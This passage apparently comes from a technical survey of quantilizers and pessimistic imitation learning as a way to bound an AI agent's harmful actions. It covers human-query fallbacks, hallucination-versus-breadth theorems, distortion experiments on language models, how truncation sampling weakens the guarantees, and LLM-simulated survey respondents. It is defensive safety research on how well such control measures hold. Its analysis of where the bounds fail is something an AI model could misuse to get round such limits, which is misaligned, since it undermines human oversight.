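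Suppose two models of the school club's treasurer remain. One assigns a probability of 60% to a raffle, 39% to a sponsor letter and 1% to fraud. The other assigns 70%, 30% and 0%. The imitator runs a raffle 60% of the time, writes a letter 30% of the time, never commits fraud, and asks the treasurer the remaining 10% of the time. Whichever model is right, the imitator takes each action on its own no more often than the treasurer would.

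This is the only pure case of missing probability, because the probability an ordinary model would have to give to other actions goes to asking a person instead. The person then acts too, which adds some probability back. If the first model is right, the club holds a raffle 60% of the time because the imitator chooses it and another 6% because the treasurer does, compared with 60% if the treasurer made every decision. In general, the combined system can at most double an action's probability, and it never does anything the person would never do.

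Cohen and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that this repairs the failure in Proposition 1, because any agent within a given KL limit of the pessimistic imitator is also within that limit of the person. A quantilizer gets a similar benefit. If the designer ranks asking below every action, the quantilizer takes each action on its own at most 1/q times as often as people do, which is Taylor's original guarantee. The designer must not rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, since that would again give some actions more probability than people give them.

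The guarantee requires the true model of the person to be on the shortlist. The designer sets a threshold, α, and a model stays on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If α is small compared with the true model's starting weight, the true model probably stays on the list permanently. But the designer doesn't know that starting weight, and a smaller α means a longer list, lower minimums and more requests for help. The guarantee doesn't apply if the learner never considered the true model at all, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is likely in many real settings.

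The experiment tests the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses types of restaurant for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this performance. It limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, given the α used here and equal starting weights, but that sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of this length.

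Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest training several models and taking the minimum across them, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. Models with similar data and designs could share an error, and the minimum would then preserve it. The method also needs a person on hand to answer queries, in the worst case every time.

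### The trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse

The pessimistic imitator leaves out some human behaviour to avoid adding anything people would not do. Work on *language generation in the limit* examines whether a learner must make this sacrifice. An opponent secretly picks a set of strings, K, from a known list of candidate sets and reveals K's members one by one. After each one, the learner must produce a new member of K. A string outside K is a hallucination, and a learner that covers only part of K lacks breadth. If K stands for everything that trusted people might do, a hallucination corresponds to extra probability on something they would never do, and a lack of breadth corresponds to missing probability on things they might do.

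For example, suppose K is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. After seeing 7, 12 and 9, a learner can safely answer 13. If it always answers above the highest number so far, it never makes a mistake, but it also never produces anything below 7. To cover more of K it must eventually try 6, which is a hallucination if K starts at 7. The learner can't establish from any finite number of examples that K has no starting point.

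Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that some learner can eventually stop hallucinating for any countable list of candidates, although their method covered less and less of K. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists, a broad class of learners, including any system that writes one token at a time, can't have full breadth without hallucinating. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), they proved that no learner of any kind can do so unless the examples would eventually allow it to identify K exactly. Allowing a finite number of omissions helps only slightly, and the condition for this weaker goal fails even for regular languages, which are far simpler than human language.

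The first of these papers also links each goal to a direction of KL divergence. Finite KL(H‖M) corresponds to breadth, and finite KL(M‖H) to avoiding hallucination. Predictive training aims for low KL(H‖M), so we should expect a learner that can't achieve both goals to keep breadth and hallucinate.

Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a lower bound on hallucination rates by Kalai and Vempala. Under certain assumptions about the data, a model's hallucination rate is at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data, minus its miscalibration and a term that shrinks as the data grows. If 5% of the facts appear only once, the model is well calibrated and the training set is large, at least about 5% of its output is false. For an imitation model, 5% extra probability would be far too much for the earlier bound on total extra probability to be useful at q = 0.01, though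 false facts and inhuman actions may not be equally common.

Results from 2026 make the trade-off look less absolute:

- Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, measure breadth as a proportion. They had already shown that a learner can stop hallucinating and still produce half of K on average, which is the most possible when the opponent can reveal the other half first. The new paper shows that for some lists, any such learner must leave arbitrarily large regions of K almost empty. A model could therefore seem broad overall and still miss nearly all of one kind of human behaviour.
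- Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, require the learner to produce the more plausible strings by a deadline. For some lists, learners that eventually stop hallucinating can end up with no guaranteed coverage on time. If the rate of hallucination only has to shrink towards zero, a learner can again cover half of K, provided that the deadlines lengthen fast enough.
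- Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, consider larger, uncountable collections of candidates. For every rate of hallucination above zero, they construct a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. They also find collections where no amount of hallucination buys more breadth.

Allowing a little hallucination can thus increase coverage a lot. That tradeoff is good for a system that people sample from directly, but worse for a quantilizer, which at q = 0.01 can raise a hallucination rate of one in 1,000 to as much as one in ten. These theorems all assume a worst-case opponent and treat every string outside K as equally wrong. They show that learners can't generally avoid both hallucination and missing coverage, but not how large either error will be when a model imitates people.

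The first paper by Kalavasis and colleagues shows that a learner can achieve full breadth without hallucination for any countable list if it also sees examples labelled as outside K. For a quantilizer, these examples would be actions that trusted people say they would never take. But people can label only the outputs they see, and they will seldom see one that M produces once in 100,000 draws. A designer could find more of these outputs by having people label the quantilizer's selections, because the same output could appear once in 1,000 draws at q = 0.01.

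### Text is not a record of what trusted people do

So far the examples have come from the people the model is meant to imitate. But language models learn mostly from general text, which includes the words of murderers in novels, swindlers in court reports and deceptive computers in science fiction. A model that reproduced this text perfectly would have no learning error, but it would still differ from H.

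Writers also favour rare and dramatic events. Suppose one in 1,000 written accounts of a kind, capable chemist ends with her poisoning someone, while one real chemist in a million does so. A perfect model of the text would make poisoning 1,000 times as likely as it is among real chemists. If poisoning scored high on the proxy utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose it one time in ten. The text also leaves out much of a real chemist's dull, harmless work, which makes dramatic actions a larger share of what remains.

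Prompting the model with a description of a good person solves only part of the problem. The prompt selects text that describes someone as good, which includes honest biographies, con artists' accounts of themselves, and thrillers whose hero turns out to be the villain. A pessimistic imitator that learns from the same text doesn't help either, because it only avoids giving actions a higher probability than they have in that text.

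A designer could train the model further on the recorded actions of people they have vetted. Such records are scarce, and predictive training on a few examples does little to remove rare behaviour the model has already learned. If the model imitates a fictional villain in one output in 4,000, this adds less than 1 nat to the total loss over 3,835 examples, the size of Carey's largest set.

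## Training experiments in which the true distribution is known

A network trained by prediction should make both errors, but theory doesn't predict how large each one is. Researchers can't measure them with human text either, because they don't know how likely people are to write a given sentence. Counting sentences doesn't help, since many good ones have probably never appeared. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke. No record can show whether a model gives this sentence the right probability. Human text also has no examples of what people wouldn't write.

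LeBrun and colleagues got round this by using a language model in place of people. They trained a GPT-2-medium, a model of a design that OpenAI published in 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as a language in its own right. Multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the exact probability of any sentence in this artificial language, so the model can serve as H. They then trained other networks, which serve as M, on its sentences. These were GPT-2 models of three sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory.

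### Too little on rare sentences, too much on scrambled ones

LeBrun and colleagues trained the learners on 1 million sentences, then drew 500,000 new ones from the artificial language and compared each sentence's probability under M with its true probability. M assigned too little probability to most of them, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Common sentences didn't gain a matching amount, unlike in mode collapse, where probability shifts from rare answers to common ones.

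Some shortfall was certain in advance, because the average of log(M(x)/H(x)) over sentences x drawn from H is −KL(H‖M), which is negative for every imperfect model. The experiment therefore contributes by showing how the error varies with rarity and where the lost probability went.

After about five passes through the data, GPT-2-medium gave both rare and common training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. A model can thus assign accurate probabilities to the actions in its records but not to equally human actions missing from them.

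LeBrun and colleagues trained learners on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sentences, 30 million in all. The errors fell at first and then levelled off, and the GPT-2 models reduced them much more efficiently than the LSTM did. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason for the slow progress. In its simplified model, item frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, and the chance of generating an item that appeared only once in the training data shrinks roughly as the amount of data to the power 1/α − 1. If α is 1.1, ten times as much data reduces that chance by only about 19%. Larger datasets keep adding new rare items, and a model that generates one has to continue from a context that was rare in its training data.

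To find where the lost probability went, LeBrun and colleagues made 30 random edits in succession to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. They scored the resulting 15 million sequences with the GPT-2-medium model trained on 30 million sentences. The model's probabilities were about right after a few edits but too high after more. Even when an ordinary sentence and a scrambled one were equally rare in the artificial language, the model underestimated the probability of the ordinary one and overestimated that of the scrambled one. It also overestimated the probability of most strings of randomly chosen tokens.

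A single model therefore makes both errors, and showing that it misses some human behaviour does not show that it adds none of its own. The shortfall on rare sentences has a benefit for a quantilizer. The disasters that people occasionally cause are also rare human actions, and a model that underestimates their probability makes its quantilizer less likely to choose them. But models underestimate rare behaviour only on average, and the probability ratio R depends on the worst exception.

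The pattern held when the learners had already trained on ordinary text, and when the model defining the language had. It also held at four settings of the language's temperature, which controls how evenly probability spreads over the possible next tokens, although the shortfall was smaller in the more varied languages. Errors on long sentences were larger than accumulation of the average per-token error would produce.

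### What the ratios leave open

These results are ratios for single sequences, but the capped bound on a quantilizer's cost depends on M's total extra probability. A large ratio can involve a negligible amount of probability. If H assigns a scrambled string a probability of 10^−60 and M assigns it 10^−50, the ratio is ten billion, yet the string will still almost never appear. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, so tiny excesses across many strings could add up.

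The total equals the total missing probability, so it can be estimated from test sentences drawn from H, without examining any of those strings. LeBrun and colleagues don't report it, but their perplexities allow a rough guess. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the text was. GPT-2-medium had a perplexity of 25.4 after 1 million sentences, and the best learner had 20.9. The true distribution should do at least as well as the best learner, so the first model gave a typical token at most about 82% of its true probability, and a typical 20-token sentence at most about a fiftieth.

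If most sentences were close to that average, nearly all of M's probability for whole sentences would be misplaced, and the capped bound would be useless. By the same calculation, about half would still be misplaced after 30 million sentences, which is far too much for q = 0.01. The real shortfalls are larger if the best learner was imperfect. However, much of the extra probability may fall on other ordinary sentences, where it would do no harm.

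The scrambled sentences are also poor stand-ins for dangerous actions, because they are mostly gibberish that a quantilizer would reject. The experiment did not separately test fluent, workable plans that people would almost never carry out.

LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a human one. They expected it to be easier to learn than a real language, because the learners included networks of the same type as the one that defined its true distribution.

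### Newer experiments

These networks are old and small by current standards. Experiments from 2026 replicate the finding about extra probability but complicate the claim that models spread probability too evenly.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, built a language in which each word depends only on the previous two. They took the probabilities from a collection of short stories. Any word that never followed a given pair in the stories had a true probability of zero, which made it easy to measure how much probability a model wrongly gave to impossible words. After training on 100 million tokens, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, still systematically gave these words some probability. Among equally common pairs, it gave impossible words more probability after those with many possible continuations.

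In their simplified analysis, the loss comes entirely from probability on words that cannot come next. If k of the d words in the vocabulary can come next, the loss late in training is about k(d − k)/(td), where t is training time. Doubling the training time therefore halves this probability but never removes it. This fits the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that even well-trained base models should still generate certain errors.

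Zucchet and colleagues found that more varied contexts were harder to learn, while LeBrun and colleagues found smaller errors in more varied languages. The two results may be compatible because Zucchet and colleagues compared equally frequent contexts within one language, while LeBrun and colleagues compared equally probable sentences across languages. A sentence with a given probability is more unusual in a less varied language.

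For larger models on real text, Zucchet and colleagues had to use a 13-billion-parameter model as a substitute for the true distribution. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family differed most from it in varied contexts, which is also where the small transformer had differed most from the true distribution. But this comparison can't detect errors that both models share.

Real language models can produce one set of outputs whose true probability is exactly zero. Before training, software splits each text into tokens in one standard way, although other splits would spell the same text. For example, a word that is normally one token could also be split into two shorter ones. These alternative splits never occur in the training data, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give each of them some probability, typically small. The error is mostly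 harmless because the text reads the same, but it makes R infinite if we treat token strings as the actions.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured spread by the chance that two independent draws from a model match. They created two artificial languages and trained 10,000 small GPT models on each, 100 at each of 100 amounts of data. In the first language, the models started from random weights and were too varied with the least data and too repetitive with most larger amounts. In the second, the models started with a preference for a few common tokens and were too repetitive. More data brought both sets of models closer to the right spread.

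Random error is enough to make models more repetitive than the true distribution. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but one model learns probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another learns 40% and 60%. The average of the two models is correct, but two draws from either model match 52% of the time instead of 50%.

A model can have too little spread and still give some tokens extra probability. A third model might give the two tokens 70% and 29%, and an impossible token 1%. Its draws match 57% of the time, so it is too repetitive, and its R is infinite. The impossible token barely affects the matching chance, which depends mainly on the common tokens. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's matching chance and the true one is at most the square root of KL(H‖M). Low KL divergence therefore guarantees roughly the right spread, but it does not limit R.

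The training algorithm also affects the balance. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, trained a small model on a language with 2,048 tokens in use and another 2,048 that never occurred. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant, which divides each adjustment to a parameter by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent adjustments. When a rare token appears, the upward adjustment is large, so Adam shrinks it heavily. The small downward adjustments that follow are shrunk less and less as the large one fades from the average. The token ends up with too little probability, especially if the average covers only a short period.

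| Training algorithm | KL(H‖M), nats | Rare tokens: share of their frequency in the data | Typical probability of an unused token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | 0.09 | 80% | 1.4 in a million |
| Adam, long memory (0.999) | 0.16 | 94% | 0.4 in a billion |
| Adam, short memory (0.95) | 0.23 | 7% | 1.3 in a trillion |

The model with the best overall fit, measured by KL divergence, gave unused tokens the most probability. Together, these tokens received about 0.3% of the probability at each step, so roughly one in four 100-token texts would contain at least one. The model trained using Adam with a short memory had the worst fit. It mostly dropped rare tokens but almost never produced unused ones.

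Kar cautions that the effect may not be measurable in large models. When a model trains on millions of tokens at a time, the effect is limited to extremely rare tokens, though fine-tuning on small batches could extend it to many more. Unused tokens are also an easy case, because a network can learn to avoid them everywhere but has no such simple rule for avoiding a harmful plan made of familiar words.

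### Estimating how often a model produces a rare output

A designer can also study M's rare outputs without knowing H. If M assigns a total probability of one in ten million to a category of harmful actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses from that category with probability at most one in 100,000. That total is hard to estimate. The designer can compute M's probability for a single sentence, but a category may contain more sentences than a computer could list, and random sampling would take billions of draws to study one-in-a-billion events.

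Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of this problem. They chose a target token and a type of input, such as English or Spanish text, and estimated how often a random input would make the model rank that token first. Some of their methods search for inputs that trigger the token, then correct for the bias the search introduces. Others use the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In two of their reported comparisons, the search methods had the lowest average errors, between a third and a half of the error from guessing the same number for every token.

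Those scores depended on a correction fitted to the true probabilities, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. A designer wouldn't have those probabilities. For the rarest tokens, with probabilities down to one in a billion, the search methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. One of the activation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it recombined parts of different activations as if they were independent.

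Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the chance of getting part of the way to the rare event, then the chance of getting further from that point, and multiplies the results. Nine stages with a 10% chance each would give one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the older activation method in small transformers with one and four layers, and the two nearly tied in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

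A quantilizer's designer should prefer errors on the high side too. An estimate of zero would suggest that the agent can never choose the harmful action, when the true limit on that probability might be substantial after dividing by q. But these methods are far from ready for that use. They cover only single tokens in tiny models, and the randomness comes from the inputs, whereas a quantilizer draws many answers to one input. The designer also has to specify the harm in advance, and the main attraction of Taylor's bound is that it doesn't require this.

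### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Text drawn directly from a language model can turn into nonsense, so developers often reduce extra probability with truncated sampling, which removes the least likely tokens at each step and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.

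Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why this helps. They describe M's distribution for each token as a mixture:

M = λ × H + (1 − λ) × U,

where U is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. Predictive training rewards this smoothing, but it does harm when the model generates text. With λ = 0.99, a 100-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one token drawn from U. One stray token can ruin the rest, since the model must then continue from a context it has never seen. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model that predicts each token from the previous four. After mixing in a uniform distribution, it produces nonsense as soon as it draws a stray token.

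On this account, truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by keeping only the tokens that have nonzero probability under H. Hewitt and colleagues score a truncation rule by adding two penalties, one for the true probability it removes and one for the probability it leaves on tokens that have zero probability under H. A designer sets the weight of each. Truncation therefore deliberately gives up some true probability to remove extra probability.

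Top-p sampling can remove plausible tokens along with impossible ones. When a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2-large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 95% removes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues propose removing a token only if its probability is below both of two thresholds, one fixed and one that is lower when many tokens are plausible. If their mixture model holds and the thresholds are right, this removes every impossible token and as little else as possible. In their tests, human readers found the resulting long documents more plausible than those from earlier methods.

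The guarantee assumes that M smooths less when many tokens are plausible. The paper that gives the guarantee calls this probably its most tenuous assumption. Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite among equally common contexts. The assumption could still hold overall if contexts with many plausible continuations are also the most common.

Truncation also causes a problem for a quantilizer because the rescaling compounds. If truncation keeps exactly 95% of the probability at each step, every surviving token becomes 1/0.95 times as likely. Over 100 tokens, a surviving sequence becomes 1/0.95^100, or about 169, times as likely as it was under M, because truncation has removed 99.4% of M's probability over whole sequences. If the removed 5% was all smoothing, the rescaling only restores the probability that H lost to smoothing. If 1% was smoothing and 4% was real human behaviour, surviving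 sequences become about 62 times as likely as under H.

The sequences that survive truncation can include harmful plans, because truncation removes unlikely tokens rather than unlikely plans. A 100-token plan in which each token has a probability of 87% survives at every step, though M would write the whole plan about once in a million times. After truncation at 95%, M could write it once in 5,900 times. If the plan scores well enough, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then choose it once in 59 times, compared with at most once in 10,000 without truncation. Many of the sequences that truncation removed were gibberish that the quantilizer would have rejected anyway.

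The system could avoid the rescaling by asking a person whenever it draws a token outside the kept set. But if each token has a 95% chance of falling inside the set, the system would finish only about 1 in 169 plans of 100 tokens without asking.

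## Surveys comparing the spread of model and human answers

Surveys let researchers compare a model with real people instead of an artificial language, as long as each question has a short list of possible answers. Nobody knows how likely people are to write a particular sentence, but the probability of a survey answer is easy to estimate from the share of respondents who choose it. If 200 of 1,000 respondents choose an answer, its probability under H is about 20%.

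Researchers usually start with an existing survey. They give the model a persona for each respondent, which may contain only a few facts, such as age, sex and education, or a long record of the person's earlier answers. The model then answers the survey questions in that persona. The distribution of these simulated answers serves as M, and the researchers compare it with the distribution of the real answers.

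*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human respondents. Of the 52 experimental papers that supported the practice, 35 checked only averages and similar group-level measures, and only 11 tested whether the model reproduced the distribution of answers. A model can match the average and still be seriously wrong. If half of all people answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, a model that always answers 3 has the right average but an infinite R, because nobody gives that answer.

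### How researchers measure spread

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio of 0 means every simulated person gave the same answer, which is complete mode collapse.

A standard deviation can't meaningfully measure the spread of answers that have no natural order, such as brands, but the number of effective categories can. It is e raised to the power of the distribution's entropy, and it counts the answers in use while giving less weight to rare ones. Five equally common answers count as five, but a 90–10 split between two answers counts as about 1.4.

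Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions. It averages M and H to get a mixture, A, and then takes

½ KL(M‖A) + ½ KL(H‖A).

With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It is never infinite, because A includes every answer that either distribution includes. This helps in surveys, where small samples often miss some answers, but it hides the errors that matter most to a quantilizer. The measure is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish missing probability from extra probability. The invented figures below are for a question with two answers, one of them rare.

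| Error | People giving the rarer answer | Model giving the same answer | Standard-deviation ratio | Jensen-Shannon divergence | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model overuses it | 5% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Model underuses it | 20% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

Both rows have the same divergence, but the first error weakens a quantilizer's guarantee by a factor of four and the second hardly weakens it.

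### Narrow answers and constant answers

Ahn and colleagues measured the spread of answers in four public datasets, using models that earlier researchers had built to simulate the respondents. The ratios below are medians across questions.

| Human data | Model | Questions | People | Standard-deviation ratio | Effective-category ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (18 behavioural studies) | GPT-4.1 | 133 | 1,728 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
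| Twin-2K-500 (a long personal survey) | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 2,057 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on human answers | 556 | 55,751 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ANES (a US election survey) | GPT-3 | 4 | 4,256 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

In the three larger datasets, the model's answers were narrower than people's on 84% to 95% of the questions where they varied at all. GPT-3, the oldest model, nearly matched the human spread, but on only four questions. Ahn and colleagues also cite replications of psychology experiments in which GPT-4's standard deviations were 45% smaller than the human ones and Claude's were 52% smaller.

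In SocSci210, the model gave every simulated person the same answer on 28 of the 556 questions, or 5%. The median in the table leaves those questions out, so it slightly overstates the spread of the model's answers. The probability ratio of a constant answer is 1 divided by the share of people who give it. On a seven-point scale, the most popular answer must have at least a seventh of the responses, so a model that always gave that answer would have an R of at most 7. If the model always gave an answer that 2% of people give, R would be 50.

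A model whose answers vary less than people's may still put some of its extra probability on answers that few people give. Ahn and colleagues tested whether the simulated answers were human answers squeezed towards an average. They adjusted the human answers to each question to match the model's average and spread, then measured the skew of each distribution, meaning how far it leaned to one side. In SocSci210, the skew of the adjusted answers correlated at 0.63 with the skew of the originals. For the model's own answers the correlation was −0.03, so the model preserved almost nothing of the original shape.

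Part of this narrowness comes from how the researchers drew the answers. In the three larger datasets they used a temperature of zero, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. If it assigned every respondent a 60% chance of saying yes, it would answer yes for all of them. A quantilizer would draw from the model's full probabilities, so M could be wider than these ratios imply.

Evidence from a higher temperature suggests that this makes little difference for some models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude models and two Llama models at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The questions came from the General Social Survey of US attitudes and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Given the same US question and persona twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer 1.1% of the time and Claude Haiku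 4.5 did so 2.6% of the time. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of the answers.

This is a practical problem for a quantilizer that draws 1,000 actions from one prompt, because nearly all the draws could be the same. The designer would have to vary the persona or the wording to get different actions to select from. M would then depend on those choices as well as on the model.

### Noodle purchases

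Some public surveys may have been in the models' training data, so a model could do well by reproducing memorized results. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a consumer experiment that their research group ran in Korea in 2010 and never released. Its 52 respondents, all in their twenties, imagined a weekly grocery trip under 12 promotions for instant noodles. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy any, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packs. Moon and colleagues put the same questions to ten models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families, giving them personas based on the respondents.

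For the number of packs, they used Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of packs the answers must shift to turn one distribution into the other. They also scored two simple predictors built from the human data. One gave the same pooled human distribution for every promotion. The other gave the human average for each promotion, with no spread.

| Predictor of quantities | Average distance from people, in packs |
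|---|---|
| Pooled human distribution | 0.64 |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.47 |
| Human average, with no spread | 2.67 |
| Worst model (a Llama 3 variant) | 3.16 |

No model beat the pooled distribution, and two did worse than the predictor with no spread. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the pooled distribution came from the same answers Moon and colleagues scored it against. They also note that the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so a predictor that ignored the promotions lost little accuracy. Even so, the best model was more than twice as far from people as a predictor that ignored the promotions.

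The models did much better at choosing brands. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pooled distribution. Moon and colleagues suggest that the prompts made the link between brand and promotion obvious. The prompts also listed each respondent's own preferences, such as 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third, so the model didn't have to work out how much people's tastes varied. A designer who has such figures can supply them, but an imitation model is meant to provide probabilities that the designer lacks.

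Asking the models to reason before answering made the fit slightly worse. The average divergence across models and questions rose from 0.264 with no reasoning to 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. Moon and colleagues think a written argument may commit the model to one conclusion. If so, a model that reasons well about a task could be worse at reproducing the variety of human actions.

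### Too much probability on rare options

One of the four studies reports extra probability on rare answers as well as a loss of variety. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and two small Llama models, to simulate staff in security operations centres, which monitor organisations for cyberattacks. The researchers compared the simulated answers with those of six experts they had surveyed, published results from 20 practitioners, and industry surveys from 2017 to 2025.

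For the 20 practitioners, they used two measures of fit. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the models looked close to people. By chi-square divergence, most of them fitted badly:

χ²(M‖H) = Σ (M(a) − H(a))² / H(a).

Dividing by H(a) gives heavy weight to any excess on a rare answer. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two results that the models get the general shape right but give rare options too much probability.

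Chi-square divergence is more useful for judging a quantilizer because it sets a minimum for R. Expanding the square shows that 1 + χ² is the average of M(a)/H(a) over the model's own answers. R is the largest value of that ratio, so it is at least 1 + χ². Giarimpampa and colleagues convert each chi-square value into a score of 1/(1 + χ²). A score of 0.2 on a question would mean an R of at least 5.

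With 20 respondents, some of the apparent excess could be sampling error. If 5% of all practitioners would choose an option, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 chose it. A model that correctly gave the option 5% would then appear to produce an answer that no practitioner gives. The prompt may also have encouraged rare answers, since it asked the model to play the whole group at once and to represent diverse viewpoints.

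In the same study, the simulated answers varied less than the experts' and tended towards moderate, generic opinions. The model may still have given rare answers too much probability, because the moderate answer can be rare on a question that divides people. Suppose 50% of experts rate a tool 1 out of 5, 45% rate it 5, and 5% rate it 3. A model that gives 3 to 80% of its simulated experts and splits the rest evenly between 1 and 5 has less than half the experts' standard deviation, but it makes a rating of 3 16 times as likely. Reduced variance can therefore produce a large R without any change in the average.

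The comparison with industry surveys found that the models' answers were about equally far from practitioners' answers in every year and didn't follow the changes in those answers between years. A designer who wants a quantilizer to imitate current professional practice can't assume that naming the year in the prompt is enough.

### Which answers disappear

Missing probability adds most to the expected cost when it falls on cautious answers, such as declining to act.

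In the noodle experiment, four of the ten models bought noodles under every promotion. Their average error in the purchase rate was 4.8 percentage points, so people declined to buy in 4.8% of their answers, or about 30 of 624. The models' probability of buying was 100% and people's was 95.2%, so the ratio for buying is 1/0.952, or 1.05. Losing the cautious answer of declining to buy therefore weakens the bound on a single decision by only 5%.

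The loss is much more serious if the decision comes up repeatedly. Suppose an agent faces 100 such choices and stops for good the first time it declines. If the choices are independent, a person would get through all 100 without declining only 0.7% of the time, but the model would do so every time. The full run of purchases is about 137 times as likely under M as under H. Declining to buy noodles does little for safety, but if a person pauses to check one step in 20 of a long task, a model of that task would lose those pauses in the same way.

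The other studies provide little data on cautious answers, often because the researchers removed them. The questionnaire for security experts offered "I'd rather not say" and "I don't know", but Giarimpampa and colleagues give no separate rates for them. In the election survey, 909 of 4,068 paired responses on political ideology (22%) included an answer coded as non-substantive, and Ahn and colleagues dropped these pairs before comparing the rest. If people gave all the non-substantive answers and a model gave none, dropping them would hide the fact that the model gave other answers 1.29 times as often as people did. Chen and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter or number and counted anything else as invalid, so any reply in which a model expressed doubt was excluded.

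### One person or a population

People who build simulated respondents could object that a good model of one person should give a narrow range of answers, because one person's answers vary less than a population's. Respondents in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. On a typical question, 61% of the variation between people was stable and 39% changed between the two occasions. The answers of a perfect model of one respondent would therefore have a standard deviation about 0.62 times that of the population.

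That is close to the ratios of 0.58 and 0.63 in the table, but it doesn't explain them. Those ratios compare many simulated people with many real ones, one answer each. If the model sampled each person's answer from that person's true distribution of answers, the combined answers would be as varied as the population's. Even if it gave only each person's typical answer, leaving out how that person's answers vary between occasions, the ratio would be about 0.78.

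The models' answers also carried too little information about individuals for the objection to apply. After subtracting the average answer to each question, Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini explained about 5% of the remaining variation in Twin-2K-500, though up to 61% was predictable. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of an imitation model, because a predictor with no spread can score higher than one whose answers vary.

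A stronger version of the objection is that Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict how one specific person would answer. If 60% of people who fit the persona say yes, the best prediction for each of them is yes, so a model that always says yes is predicting as well as it can. By that standard, GPT-4.1-mini's answers were too varied. A forecaster who could explain only 5% of the differences between people would minimise squared error by giving guesses with about a quarter of the human spread.

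Whether compression is an error therefore depends on which human distribution the designer has in mind. If H is the population that fits the persona, a model that always says yes has an R of 1.67 in this example. If H is a single person, a narrow model is right only when it centres on that person's answers. For example, if the population splits evenly between yes and no but the chosen person says no 95% of the time, a model that matches the population exactly makes a yes ten times as likely as it should be.

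Personas also create errors that don't show in the overall spread, because models exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in a model's answers. In every political group, between 13% and 24% of real people had a great deal of confidence. If a model gave that answer for everyone in the group with the lowest share, its ratio there would be 7.7 (100% divided by 13%). The simulated population as a whole could still look as varied as the real one if other groups gave different answers.

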